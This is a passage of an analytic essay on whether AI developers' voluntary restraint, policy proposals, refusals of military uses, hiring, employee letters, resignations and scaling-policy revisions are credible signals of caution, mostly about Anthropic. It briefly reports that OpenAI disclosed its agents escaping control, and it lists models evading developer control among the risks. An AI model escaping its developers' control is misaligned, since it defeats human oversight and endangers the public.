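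Even what a regulator learns about costs may not apply to other companies. In Denicolò's model, the government knows how much harder compliance is for the rival. But a real regulator that watches a rich laboratory set up an elaborate testing program learns little about what the program would cost a laboratory a tenth of the size.

### Restraint that keeps a rule away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) starts from the cost of campaigning for a stricter rule, since supporters have to inform themselves, organize and lobby. Suppose a rule would be worth 100 to the public but a campaign for it would cost 40. The public expects a net gain of 60, so it will stay out of politics if companies voluntarily offer measures worth 60. If a campaign costs only 10, companies have to offer 90 to prevent it, and may prefer to fight. If it costs more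 than 100, they don't need to offer anything.

The main condition is therefore that political action costs the public something, but not so much that companies can ignore the threat of it. In the full model, voluntary measures also leave the public with less to demand and give companies more reason to resist further demands. Maxwell and colleagues prove that if neither side's lobbying much changes the effectiveness of the other's, successful preemption leaves both sides better off than a political fight over an industry that had done nothing.

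That reassuring result assumes that companies cannot reverse their restraint, for example because they have built it into their factories. But an AI developer can abandon a waiting period as soon as a bill fails. Preempting regulation is also harder for companies that don't coordinate, because each would like the others to make the sacrifice. A company will restrain itself only if its own contribution is needed to keep the public from organizing.

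To test the idea, Maxwell and colleagues studied US releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required the cuts. They used membership in two conservation groups, relative to a state's population, as a measure of the threat of regulation. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they first predicted membership from other characteristics of each state, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries, and made larger cuts over the period.

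This fits the theory, but an educated population that joins conservation groups might also include managers who dislike pollution or customers who avoid polluters. Companies also didn't need to sign anything to respond to the threat. A federal program launched in 1991 invited them to pledge cuts in the same 17 chemicals, and Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that participation was not associated with the decline in releases. As with Responsible Care, a regulator would have learned little from the list of participants.

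A regulator that suspects preemption should infer from the companies' restraint that they take the threat of a rule seriously and would rather adopt voluntary measures than fight it, not that they are cautious. It should also suspect that they could do more, since they have an incentive to do only enough to keep the public quiet.

A company's attitude to legislation helps to show whether it wants to preempt regulation or burden its rivals. Denicolò points out that a company with the first motive would most like the stricter rule never to pass, while one with the second may lobby for it. A careful company may lobby for it too, so a regulator can also compare what the rule would cost each firm. In Denicolò's example with two established competitors, the efficient firm profits from the rule only if the rival's extra cost is larger than the efficient firm's own cost of complying. Support for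 a rule that burdens every company equally would then be hard to explain by profit, except that an incumbent may gain if the rule keeps a new competitor out of the market.

### Anthropic's principles and its draft bill

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed treating AI models somewhat like airplanes. Qualified third parties would test models above a threshold of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favoritism. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised substantial financial support for it. Amodei called these "first steps to signal our seriousness."

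In his November essay, Amodei went further and listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced development. He also described the company's first voluntary steps toward them. In December he added that federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed.

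This is hard to explain as simple preemption. A company that wanted no law would be unwise to publish one, and one company's restraint is unlikely to satisfy people who want rules for the whole industry. The timing still leaves room for doubt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. If a stricter law has become more likely, even a company that would have preferred no law has reason to help write it.

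The motive of burdening rivals is harder to rule out. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and follows its own 14-day rule, so a law requiring such practices would disrupt it less than a competitor starting from nothing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against leaving the pace to Amodei and observes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. A common speed limit could help preserve that lead. But if the company with the most capable models also gets the most help from them in its research, a wait before using them would slow it more than anyone else.

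A bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress cast doubt on how much regulation the company really wanted. Politico published the draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

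Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main alternative in Congress. He thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. Business interests seemed to him to have won out over safety, which is a charge of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates reacted so angrily that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

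Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text only put the company's June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out other things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a negotiating text need not contain everything its author wants, but was troubled that Anthropic would offer this one as a starting point as late as September. That objection is the more useful one for a regulator, because a confidential draft gives some indication of what a company would settle for, while a public essay mostly shows what it would like people to think it wants.

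Amodei answered at length on December 7, in a post that 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translated in full. He wrote that congressional offices had asked for the text and that Anthropic had never meant it as a complete bill. He admitted that the packaging had wrongly made it look complete and that the part overriding state law was too broad. He had not read it himself, because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. If so, the draft is weaker evidence of what he wants, but his not reading it suggests that Anthropic took too little care with a text it was giving to legislators.

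He also defended requiring the government to justify its decisions, for example in court. He thinks agencies with unlimited power over releases often escape any rigorous procedure and end up more lenient, while agencies that must explain themselves become stricter. That could be true, but it concerns who reviews a decision and doesn't explain why the government should have to wait until a risk is imminent.

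Amodei wrote that he read economic theory on regulatory capture in 2024, when California was considering a safety bill called SB 1047. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' application of the idea to AI makes almost no sense. By his account, he wrote much of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments to the bill, tried to soften other companies' opposition, and called the governor after Anthropic sent a cautiously supportive letter. He says Anthropic later wanted a stronger version of SB-53 than the one California passed. Much of this happened in private, so regulators would have to check his account with the legislators involved.

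A firm can have a competitive motive for supporting a rule without having captured the regulator. In Denicolò's model, the government serves the public, and the efficient firm still profits from the rule. A regulator could therefore adopt one of Amodei's proposals on its merits without deciding whether he is sincere, as long as it checks the costs for itself. A weak law is different. De Bettignies and Robinson describe settings in which a firm does best by lobbying for inefficient rules and then profiting from its reputation as a good citizen under them, because it has employees who value correcting social ills. On that theory, a firm could lobby for a weak bill and practice generous voluntary restraint as part of the same strategy.

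Amodei's December post makes this easier to test. He promised that Anthropic would support all five principles and said this would soon become clear. If the company backs a strong bill only while the bill has no chance of passing, or proposes amendments that exempt its own next model, outsiders can point to a specific promise when they criticize it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", which endangered its business with the military and military contractors. In his June essay, Amodei explained that he feared an automated army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would resist, and that AI could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information.

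A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the military's terms. Suppose half of careful developers would refuse them and a tenth of careless ones would. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the developer was careful should then raise that to 83% after seeing it refuse. The designation adds to this evidence only to the extent that Anthropic expected something like it when it refused.

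Pentagon officials saw Anthropic's refusal as obstruction, a view they could hold even if they believed the refusal was sincere. A military buyer wants to know whether a supplier will do as it is asked in a crisis. A company that sincerely objects to some uses is more likely to refuse again than one that is bluffing for a better price, so proof of its sincerity makes it a less attractive supplier. The same refusal can therefore improve a company's standing with a safety regulator and damage it with a defense department in the same government.

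The refusal is also evidence of a particular kind of caution, since a company may feel strongly about surveillance and still test its own models carelessly. Amodei attributes the hostility of parts of the government partly to Anthropic's campaign for AI laws and its willingness to fight for them. If he is right, the refusal alone may have done the company less harm than the designation suggests. Since the national security directive of June, a developer that keeps such limits has known the consequences in advance.

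### When the government asks for restraint

The government has also asked developers for more caution. Amodei welcomed the Trump administration's June 2026 executive order as an incremental step toward a greater role for government in AI. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That request was not a law, but a company that has watched the Pentagon punish a competitor may not feel free to decline.

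In an earlier example, an unrequested delay raised a regulator's probability that a developer was careful from 50% to 67%. If officials request the delay, perhaps 98% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones will agree to it. Compliance then raises the probability only to 52%, while refusal lowers it to 17%, so the regulator learns mostly from the few companies that refuse.

A developer can still stand out by doing more than officials ask. Suppose officials request four weeks of testing, and refusing would cost a company 500 in lost contracts and goodwill. In the running example, four weeks costs the careless developer 360, so it complies even if nobody thinks better of it. The careful developer has to wait another four weeks, eight in total, to show that it is careful. The requested weeks cost less if every company gets the same request, but the extra weeks still put a company behind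 its rivals.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview two months before the executive order. Outsiders would have learned much less about the company if it had done so after a government request, though the restriction might have protected the public just as well.

If Congress went beyond requests and required every developer to wait before using a new model to build the next, Anthropic's 14-day wait would no longer distinguish it from other developers. A company that had adopted the wait only for its reputation would have a reason to oppose the law, unless it expected the law to hurt its rivals more. A careful company would also lose that distinction, but it would get the slower pace of development it wanted.

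## What recruits and employees conclude

Several companies compete to hire the few people who know how to build the most advanced AI models. If many of these researchers would rather work for a careful developer, restraint can attract better applicants or lower pay demands, which would offset part of what the developer loses by it. Whether this makes restraint better evidence of caution depends on what these researchers do after a careless company hires them.

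If easier hiring adds 180 to the prize of 360 in the running example, the shortest delay that separates the types rises from four weeks to six, as it would with any other extra reward. But people who chose an employer for its caution may object when it skips a test, refuse to work on a release, or leave and tell a journalist why. If a careless developer can't identify these people at interview and expects to lose 240 from such trouble, its total prize falls to 300, and a delay of less than four weeks is enough to deter it.

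| Effect of attracting safety-minded researchers | Careless developer's prize | Delays that separate the types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 4 to 9 weeks |
| Worth 180 to both developers | 540 | 6 to 13.5 weeks |
| Worth 180 to both, but causes the careless one trouble worth 240 | 300 | 3.3 to 13.5 weeks |

A careless developer can avoid most of the trouble by giving its safety researchers a good budget but no say over releases. It then gets the full 540, and employing them only makes imitation more attractive. A recruit would therefore learn more by asking when the safety team last stopped something than by asking how big it is.

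A company may also want conscientious staff for reasons unrelated to safety. *Corporate Social Responsibility and workers' motivation at the industry equilibrium* (Hiller and Raffin, 2018) presents a model in which firms can use social responsibility strategically to identify responsible workers and get more effort from them. A developer that cared only about profit might hold back an AI model for the same reason.

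### What candidates tell the companies they reject

Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general strategy a "Race to the Top", in which competition for talent spreads good practices through the industry.

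If competition for recruits leads rivals to adopt one of Anthropic's safety practices, Anthropic needs a new one to stand out. The public may still be safer, but less so if rivals copy only the part that candidates can see. For example, a company that hears it is losing people over safety testing could do more testing, or it could just talk about testing more often in interviews.

Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may name a practice because Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture. Suppose 20 of 100 new recruits came because of a practice, and another 40 only say they did because it sounds right. A rival that believes all 60 will think the practice attracted three times as many recruits as it did. The recruits already have the job by the time Amodei asks, which reduces the pressure, but few would want to tell their new chief executive that they came for the money.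 A candidate's stated reason is more convincing if they turned down a better-paid offer.

### Experiments on ordinary workers

Economists have tested whether workers accept lower pay from employers that seem socially responsible. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran two experiments on people who didn't know they were being studied. In the first, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a minute of interpreting images. Burbano then drew a wage at random and gave the job only to workers whose minimum was no higher than that wage, so nobody gained by misstating their minimum.

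Among the 434 workers, those who had first read about the company's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, while the others asked for 15.8 cents, a difference that was only marginally significant. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message about giving, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

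In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Among 79 applicants, those who had read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' $131. A few extreme bids account for part of the difference. Without the top and bottom 2%, and with some controls for the applicants' characteristics, it was about $33. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, which may have had its own effect.

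The start-up had only stated a goal, so these applicants were rewarding a claim any company could make. If AI researchers did the same, a careless developer could gain the same hiring advantage without delaying anything. Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggests why people respond. Those who took the charitable program as a sign that the employer treated its workers well asked for almost 4 cents less than those who didn't.

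Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job and how well they work. They founded a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people responded, and each received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Some emails added four sentences saying that the company served charitable clients at cost. Those sentences raised the application rate by about 24%, three quarters as much as the extra $4 an hour did.

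The company hired 170 people for ten days each. Those who had applied after reading about the charitable work were faster and more accurate, and Hedblom and colleagues estimate that they cost about 25% less per unit of output. At that rate, a company with more than 411 such workers would make money by spending $1 million a year on social responsibility. A large employer that cared only about profit would therefore spend it too, so no one could infer the employer's values from the spending.

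*Corporate Social Responsibility as a Signal in the Labor Market* (Dadon, Villeval and Zultan, 2024) examines whether workers are right to expect better treatment from a generous employer. In its model, employers donate to charity partly to suggest that they would also help a worker in trouble, and selfish employers copy the donation if it is cheap enough. About 250 people then played a game based on this model in a laboratory in Lyon. Employers offered a wage and decided whether to give 10 points to charity. In one condition, workers had a 25% chance of losing their earnings, and the employer could promise 10 points to protect them.

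Employers promised protection in 65% of the periods when they had donated and 43% of the periods when they hadn't. This association was no longer statistically significant after Dadon and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics, although they had less data for that test. Workers at risk of a loss weren't significantly more responsive to donations than those at no risk. The theory fitted men better than women, but Dadon and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs a separate test.

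Corporate social responsibility can even make staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people to transcribe images and found that 24% more of them shirked when the employer engaged in social responsibility. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an earlier version of the study, with more than 3,000 workers. List and Momeni paid part of the wage in advance, to tempt workers to take the money and leave or to report readable images as unreadable. The number of cheaters rose most, by 30%, when the employer presented its donation to UNICEF as a gift on the workers' behalf.

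List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to a lapse. Employees who are proud of their company's restraint might likewise excuse skipping a check, but the experiment is weak evidence for that because it used temporary workers and was designed to provoke cheating.

The employer's apparent motive also matters. According to Chicago Booth, Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier found that workers were more impressed by companies that simply gave to charity than by companies that gave after market research indicated a business benefit. Amodei's explanation of how well responsible practices attract recruits may therefore make those practices slightly less attractive to them.

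### What differs for AI researchers

These percentages cannot be applied directly to AI salaries. A researcher who accepts 12% less over several years may give up enough money to buy a house, whereas a worker who accepts 2 cents less for a minute's work loses almost nothing. Researchers can also ask friends inside a company what it is like, so the company should gain less from an empty statement than the start-up did on Elance.

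Restraint will put some researchers off. Someone who wants to train the largest possible model may not want to join a company that has just postponed its next one. If these are the people a careless developer most wants to hire, losing them would hurt it more than it would hurt a careful developer, which would make a delay harder for the careless developer to copy.

Hiring and retention figures could show which employers researchers choose, but only after allowing for pay and company growth. Suppose one developer keeps 90% of its staff over a year and another keeps 80%. The first may have a better reputation for safety, or its shares may have tripled in value, so that employees would lose a lot of money by leaving before their shares vested. It may also have grown quickly, in which case many of its staff are recent hires who have had little time to become unhappy. Figures from investors need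 particular care, because an investor with a stake in a company gains if the company looks like a good place to work.

A better test would compare employees with similar pay and length of service before and after a change in safety policy. If Anthropic's safety researchers had started leaving faster after it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, but its accountants hadn't, pay and growth would be poor explanations for the departures. Departures after the company's stock market listing in November will be harder to interpret, since some people may leave because they can afford to.

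### Employees as witnesses

People who work at a developer have much less to guess, since they can see whether a pause or a staff transfer is real. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, proposes legal limits on how companies divide their computing power. It suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce these limits if the penalties were harsh, though AI Futures Project would prefer auditors with extensive access.

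Employees have their own reasons to speak or stay quiet, so outsiders have to judge their statements as signals too. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape only a week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the signers' worries were unusually easy to explain.

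Many of them risked little by signing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. He credits the letter's success to careful wording, which let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. He still considers the letter strong evidence that many employees expect AI research to speed up soon and are frightened of the consequences.

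Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn on the first evening. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI, but its employees could also see their chief executive's name on the list. Signing probably took more courage at a company that hadn't endorsed the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from July 28, lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others presumably thought signing openly could hurt them.

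The letter focuses more on the race than on any one company. It describes each developer as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which supports the idea that competition limits voluntary delay. In a signed individual comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company seeking credit for its caution would probably not have chosen those words.

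### What a resignation reveals

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. He told her that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

The lost equity makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as insincere. It is weaker evidence that he is right, because a resignation depends on the employee's values as well as the employer's conduct. Suppose two researchers have seen the same failures and each would lose $2 million by leaving. One would give up as much as $3 million to stop taking part, so he resigns. The other would give up at most $1 million, so she stays, although she thinks no better of the company. A resignation therefore shows that one person objects at least strongly enough to give up the money, and how strong an objection that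 implies depends on how rich the person already was and what other work they could get.

A company can't prove its caution by pointing out that nobody has quit. When its share price rises, every employee with unvested shares gains more by staying, including those who have lost confidence in the company.

Comparing companies by their number of resignations can also mislead. Suppose a careful developer employs 200 people who would consider leaving on principle, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. A careless developer employs 20 such people, each with a 5% chance. The careful developer should expect two protest resignations a year, and the careless developer should expect one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have had prominent resignations over safety in recent years.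 To judge between them, an outsider would need to know how many people at each company might have resigned but didn't.

Coxon's complaint also covered Anthropic's competitors, so it gives a recruit more reason to avoid the whole industry than to prefer OpenAI. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that his case was unusual because important people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

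Hubinger's agreement is better evidence about the facts than a second resignation would have been, because he still had an employer to protect. It also suggests that Anthropic lets senior staff criticize it in public, a policy that would do more harm to a careless company if its staff had worse things to report. But a company can tolerate criticism without acting on it. Nolan reported in November that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it was pushing the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

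### Secrecy agreements

Outsiders can learn from resignations only if the people who leave are free to explain why. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

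Suppose ten worried employees leave a careless developer each year and two leave a careful one of the same size. If all of them spoke, outsiders could easily tell the companies apart. Now suppose an agreement makes each of them 90% likely to stay silent. The chance that outsiders hear no complaints in a given year is then about 35% for the careless developer and 81% for the careful one. A recruit who thought a company was 50% likely to be careful should raise that estimate to only about 70% after a quiet year.

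Secrecy reduces the number of complaints outsiders hear from former employees, but it makes the ones they do hear more credible. Someone who risks a lawsuit or the loss of valuable shares to criticize a former employer is more likely to be sincere than someone who risks nothing.

A developer can signal its caution by releasing current and former staff from any promise not to criticize its safety work. A careful company risks little by doing this, and much less than a careless one, because its staff have less to reveal. Unlike a delay, it also doesn't put the company behind its rivals. The release would have to cover former staff, since they are the ones who know what the company did before it decided to look open. It would also have to protect their shares, or many would still find it safer to say nothing.

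## How trust is built, spent and lost

Outsiders can judge a company that has been in business for years on its whole record of promises, delays and releases. Years of good conduct seem to be better evidence of caution than a single pause, but how much better depends on what a careless developer could gain by behaving well for a while.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that such patience can be worthwhile. In their model, a chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to open. Fighting a competitor with low prices costs the store money. If everyone knew that the store disliked fighting, it wouldn't fight in the last town, where there are no later competitors to deter. It would then have no reason to fight in the town before that, or in any other. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, even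 a store that dislikes it will fight in the early towns to keep them unsure, and will start to give in only near the end.

In 1985, Joel Sobel applied similar reasoning to trust. In his model, a person relies on an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. The enemy gives honest, useful advice while little is at stake, and deceives the person once the stakes are high enough.

### A small test before a large one

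Suppose a developer will release two models, and safety requires a delay of one week before the first and ten weeks before the second. A careful developer would take both delays even if nobody were watching. A careless one loses a net 90 for each week of delay, as in the running example. A regulator sees whether the developer took the first delay, then decides whether to supervise the second release. Supervision would force the developer to wait the full ten weeks and would lower the regulator's payoff by 100, while the harm from a skipped second delay would lower it by 400. The regulator should therefore leave the second release unsupervised only if the developer is at least 75% likely to be careful.

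If the regulator starts out 80% confident that a developer is careful, it doesn't supervise one that took the first delay. A careless developer therefore takes that delay too, giving up 90 on the first release to save 900 on the second. Since every developer takes the first delay, the regulator learns nothing from it, and the one developer in five that is careless skips the second.

A regulator with a prior of 50% learns something from the first delay, because only a third of careless developers take it in equilibrium. If they all did, this regulator would always supervise, and they would gain nothing by waiting. With a third taking it, a good record raises the probability that a developer is careful to 75%. At that probability the regulator is indifferent between supervising and not supervising, and it leaves 10% of developers with good records unsupervised. A careless developer that takes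 the first delay loses 90 for a 10% chance of saving 900, so on average it breaks even.

Suppose the trusting regulator faced a third model, released between the other two, that also needed a one-week delay. The regulator could be certain that the developer would take that delay, but still only 80% sure about the ten-week one. A good record therefore gives the weakest evidence about the highest-stakes decision, which outsiders most need to predict. More small delays would not help much. When the regulator trusts any developer that passes the first test, the test separates careful developers from careless ones only if passing costs a careless developer at least 900, the amount it hopes to save later.

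Good conduct is better evidence of caution if the developer did not foresee how valuable a reputation for caution would be. A careless developer that saw only a 5% chance of facing the second decision would expect to save 45, so it would not give up 90 for that reputation. In principle, this makes restraint from before AI was profitable more informative. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing extremely powerful AI long before they had much to sell, so they could have foreseen the reputation's value.

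A company's record can also restrain it, because the company has a good name to lose. Patell and Guest note that this is part of why a reputation for restraint makes a state's promises more credible. But, as with the power shift problem, a reputation protects least when the gain from betrayal is largest.

### When the type changes

Unlike the developers in these models, real developers can change type, so a signal that was accurate when they sent it may be out of date by the time it matters. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem.

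They add a probability *p* that a restrained state becomes aggressive before it acquires its decisive advantage. Its rival, having received a convincing signal, now expects to lose *p* × *VB* if it waits and *c* if it attacks. It will hold off only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*VB*.

With the invented numbers used earlier, that limit is 10%. If the chance of a shift is 3% a year, it is about 9% over three years and about 11% over four. The rival would hold off if it expected the advantage to arrive in three years but would attack if it expected four, although the signal and the sender's present intentions are the same in both cases.

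This calculation assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage. A heavy enough penalty would prevent that no matter who was in charge, unless becoming aggressive also increased what the state would gain by breaking its word.

A company's conduct can change even if nobody's values do. If the careful developer in the running example finds that its models have become twice as profitable, a week of delay costs it a net 140 instead of 40. It may then refuse a delay it would once have accepted, and outsiders who relied on its earlier conduct will wrongly predict what it does next.

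### The pause that Anthropic promised

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting these protocols unilaterally and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect".

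Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the promise in May 2025. It required the company to compare any model in pretraining with an existing model that needed stronger security than the company had yet put in place. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" until that security was ready. In the most serious cases, Anthropic would delete a model's weights.

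A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The company could also rewrite the whole policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that had no veto under this procedure.

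Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the previous version on February 24, 2026. It separated what the company planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The company retained a promise to delay, but only in certain situations. Two of these involve "highly capable" models, such as one that could achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

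| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
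| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It described the roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments. In some cases an outside reviewer would have to comment on the report. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) three more times by the end of May, and the policy reached version 3.4 in July.

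Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quoted. Anthropic's policy argues that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

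### A broken promise or a corrected one

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the change as part of a trend of companies weakening their commitments as the profits at stake grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. On the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article, a reader reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

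Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewriting of its policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But he admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if competitors did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The dispute over wording goes back to the evaluator METR, with which Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an early description of them, in which a developer promises to delay "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

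Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the promise was harming Anthropic's judgment. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He knew of no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for several years, or coming close to it. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But pledges of this kind generally have this problem, because a heavier penalty for admitting danger gives a company more reason not to find any.

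He also doubted that a pause would have alerted the world. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer show that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped for years while the evidence was this uncertain might only have persuaded others that it was raising a false alarm.

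The two readings differ over what a careful developer would have done. Suppose an observer initially gives Anthropic a 50% chance of being careful and expects three quarters of careless developers to drop such a promise under these conditions. If only a tenth of careful developers would do the same, the revision should lower that estimate to about 12%. If half would, it should fall to 40%. If careful developers would be just as likely as careless ones to drop the promise, as Karnofsky's argument suggests, the observer has no reason to change the estimate, though they should expect fewer unilateral pauses from any developer.

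Changing the promise early seems to count in Anthropic's favor, because a careless company might have kept it, and the credit for it, until the day it had to pause. But Karnofsky himself thought a last-minute change would have looked much worse, and a careless company could have foreseen that and changed early too.

The record before the revision is also inconclusive. Anthropic kept its policy when that required new security measures and filters that sometimes annoyed customers, and Karnofsky credits the policy with protections that the company would not otherwise have achieved. But it dropped the promise that might have delayed it by years. A careless developer in the two-release example would do the same, but so would a careful one that thought a long pause by itself would achieve nothing. The six-week postponement of pretraining in November, when no policy required it, is some evidence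 against the harshest interpretation, but it was a much smaller sacrifice than the one Anthropic had declined to promise.

The February commitments may not provide a clearer test soon. Anthropic promised to delay if it had a clear lead, but the leading companies are usually only months apart, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is clear.

### Twenty percent of what?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

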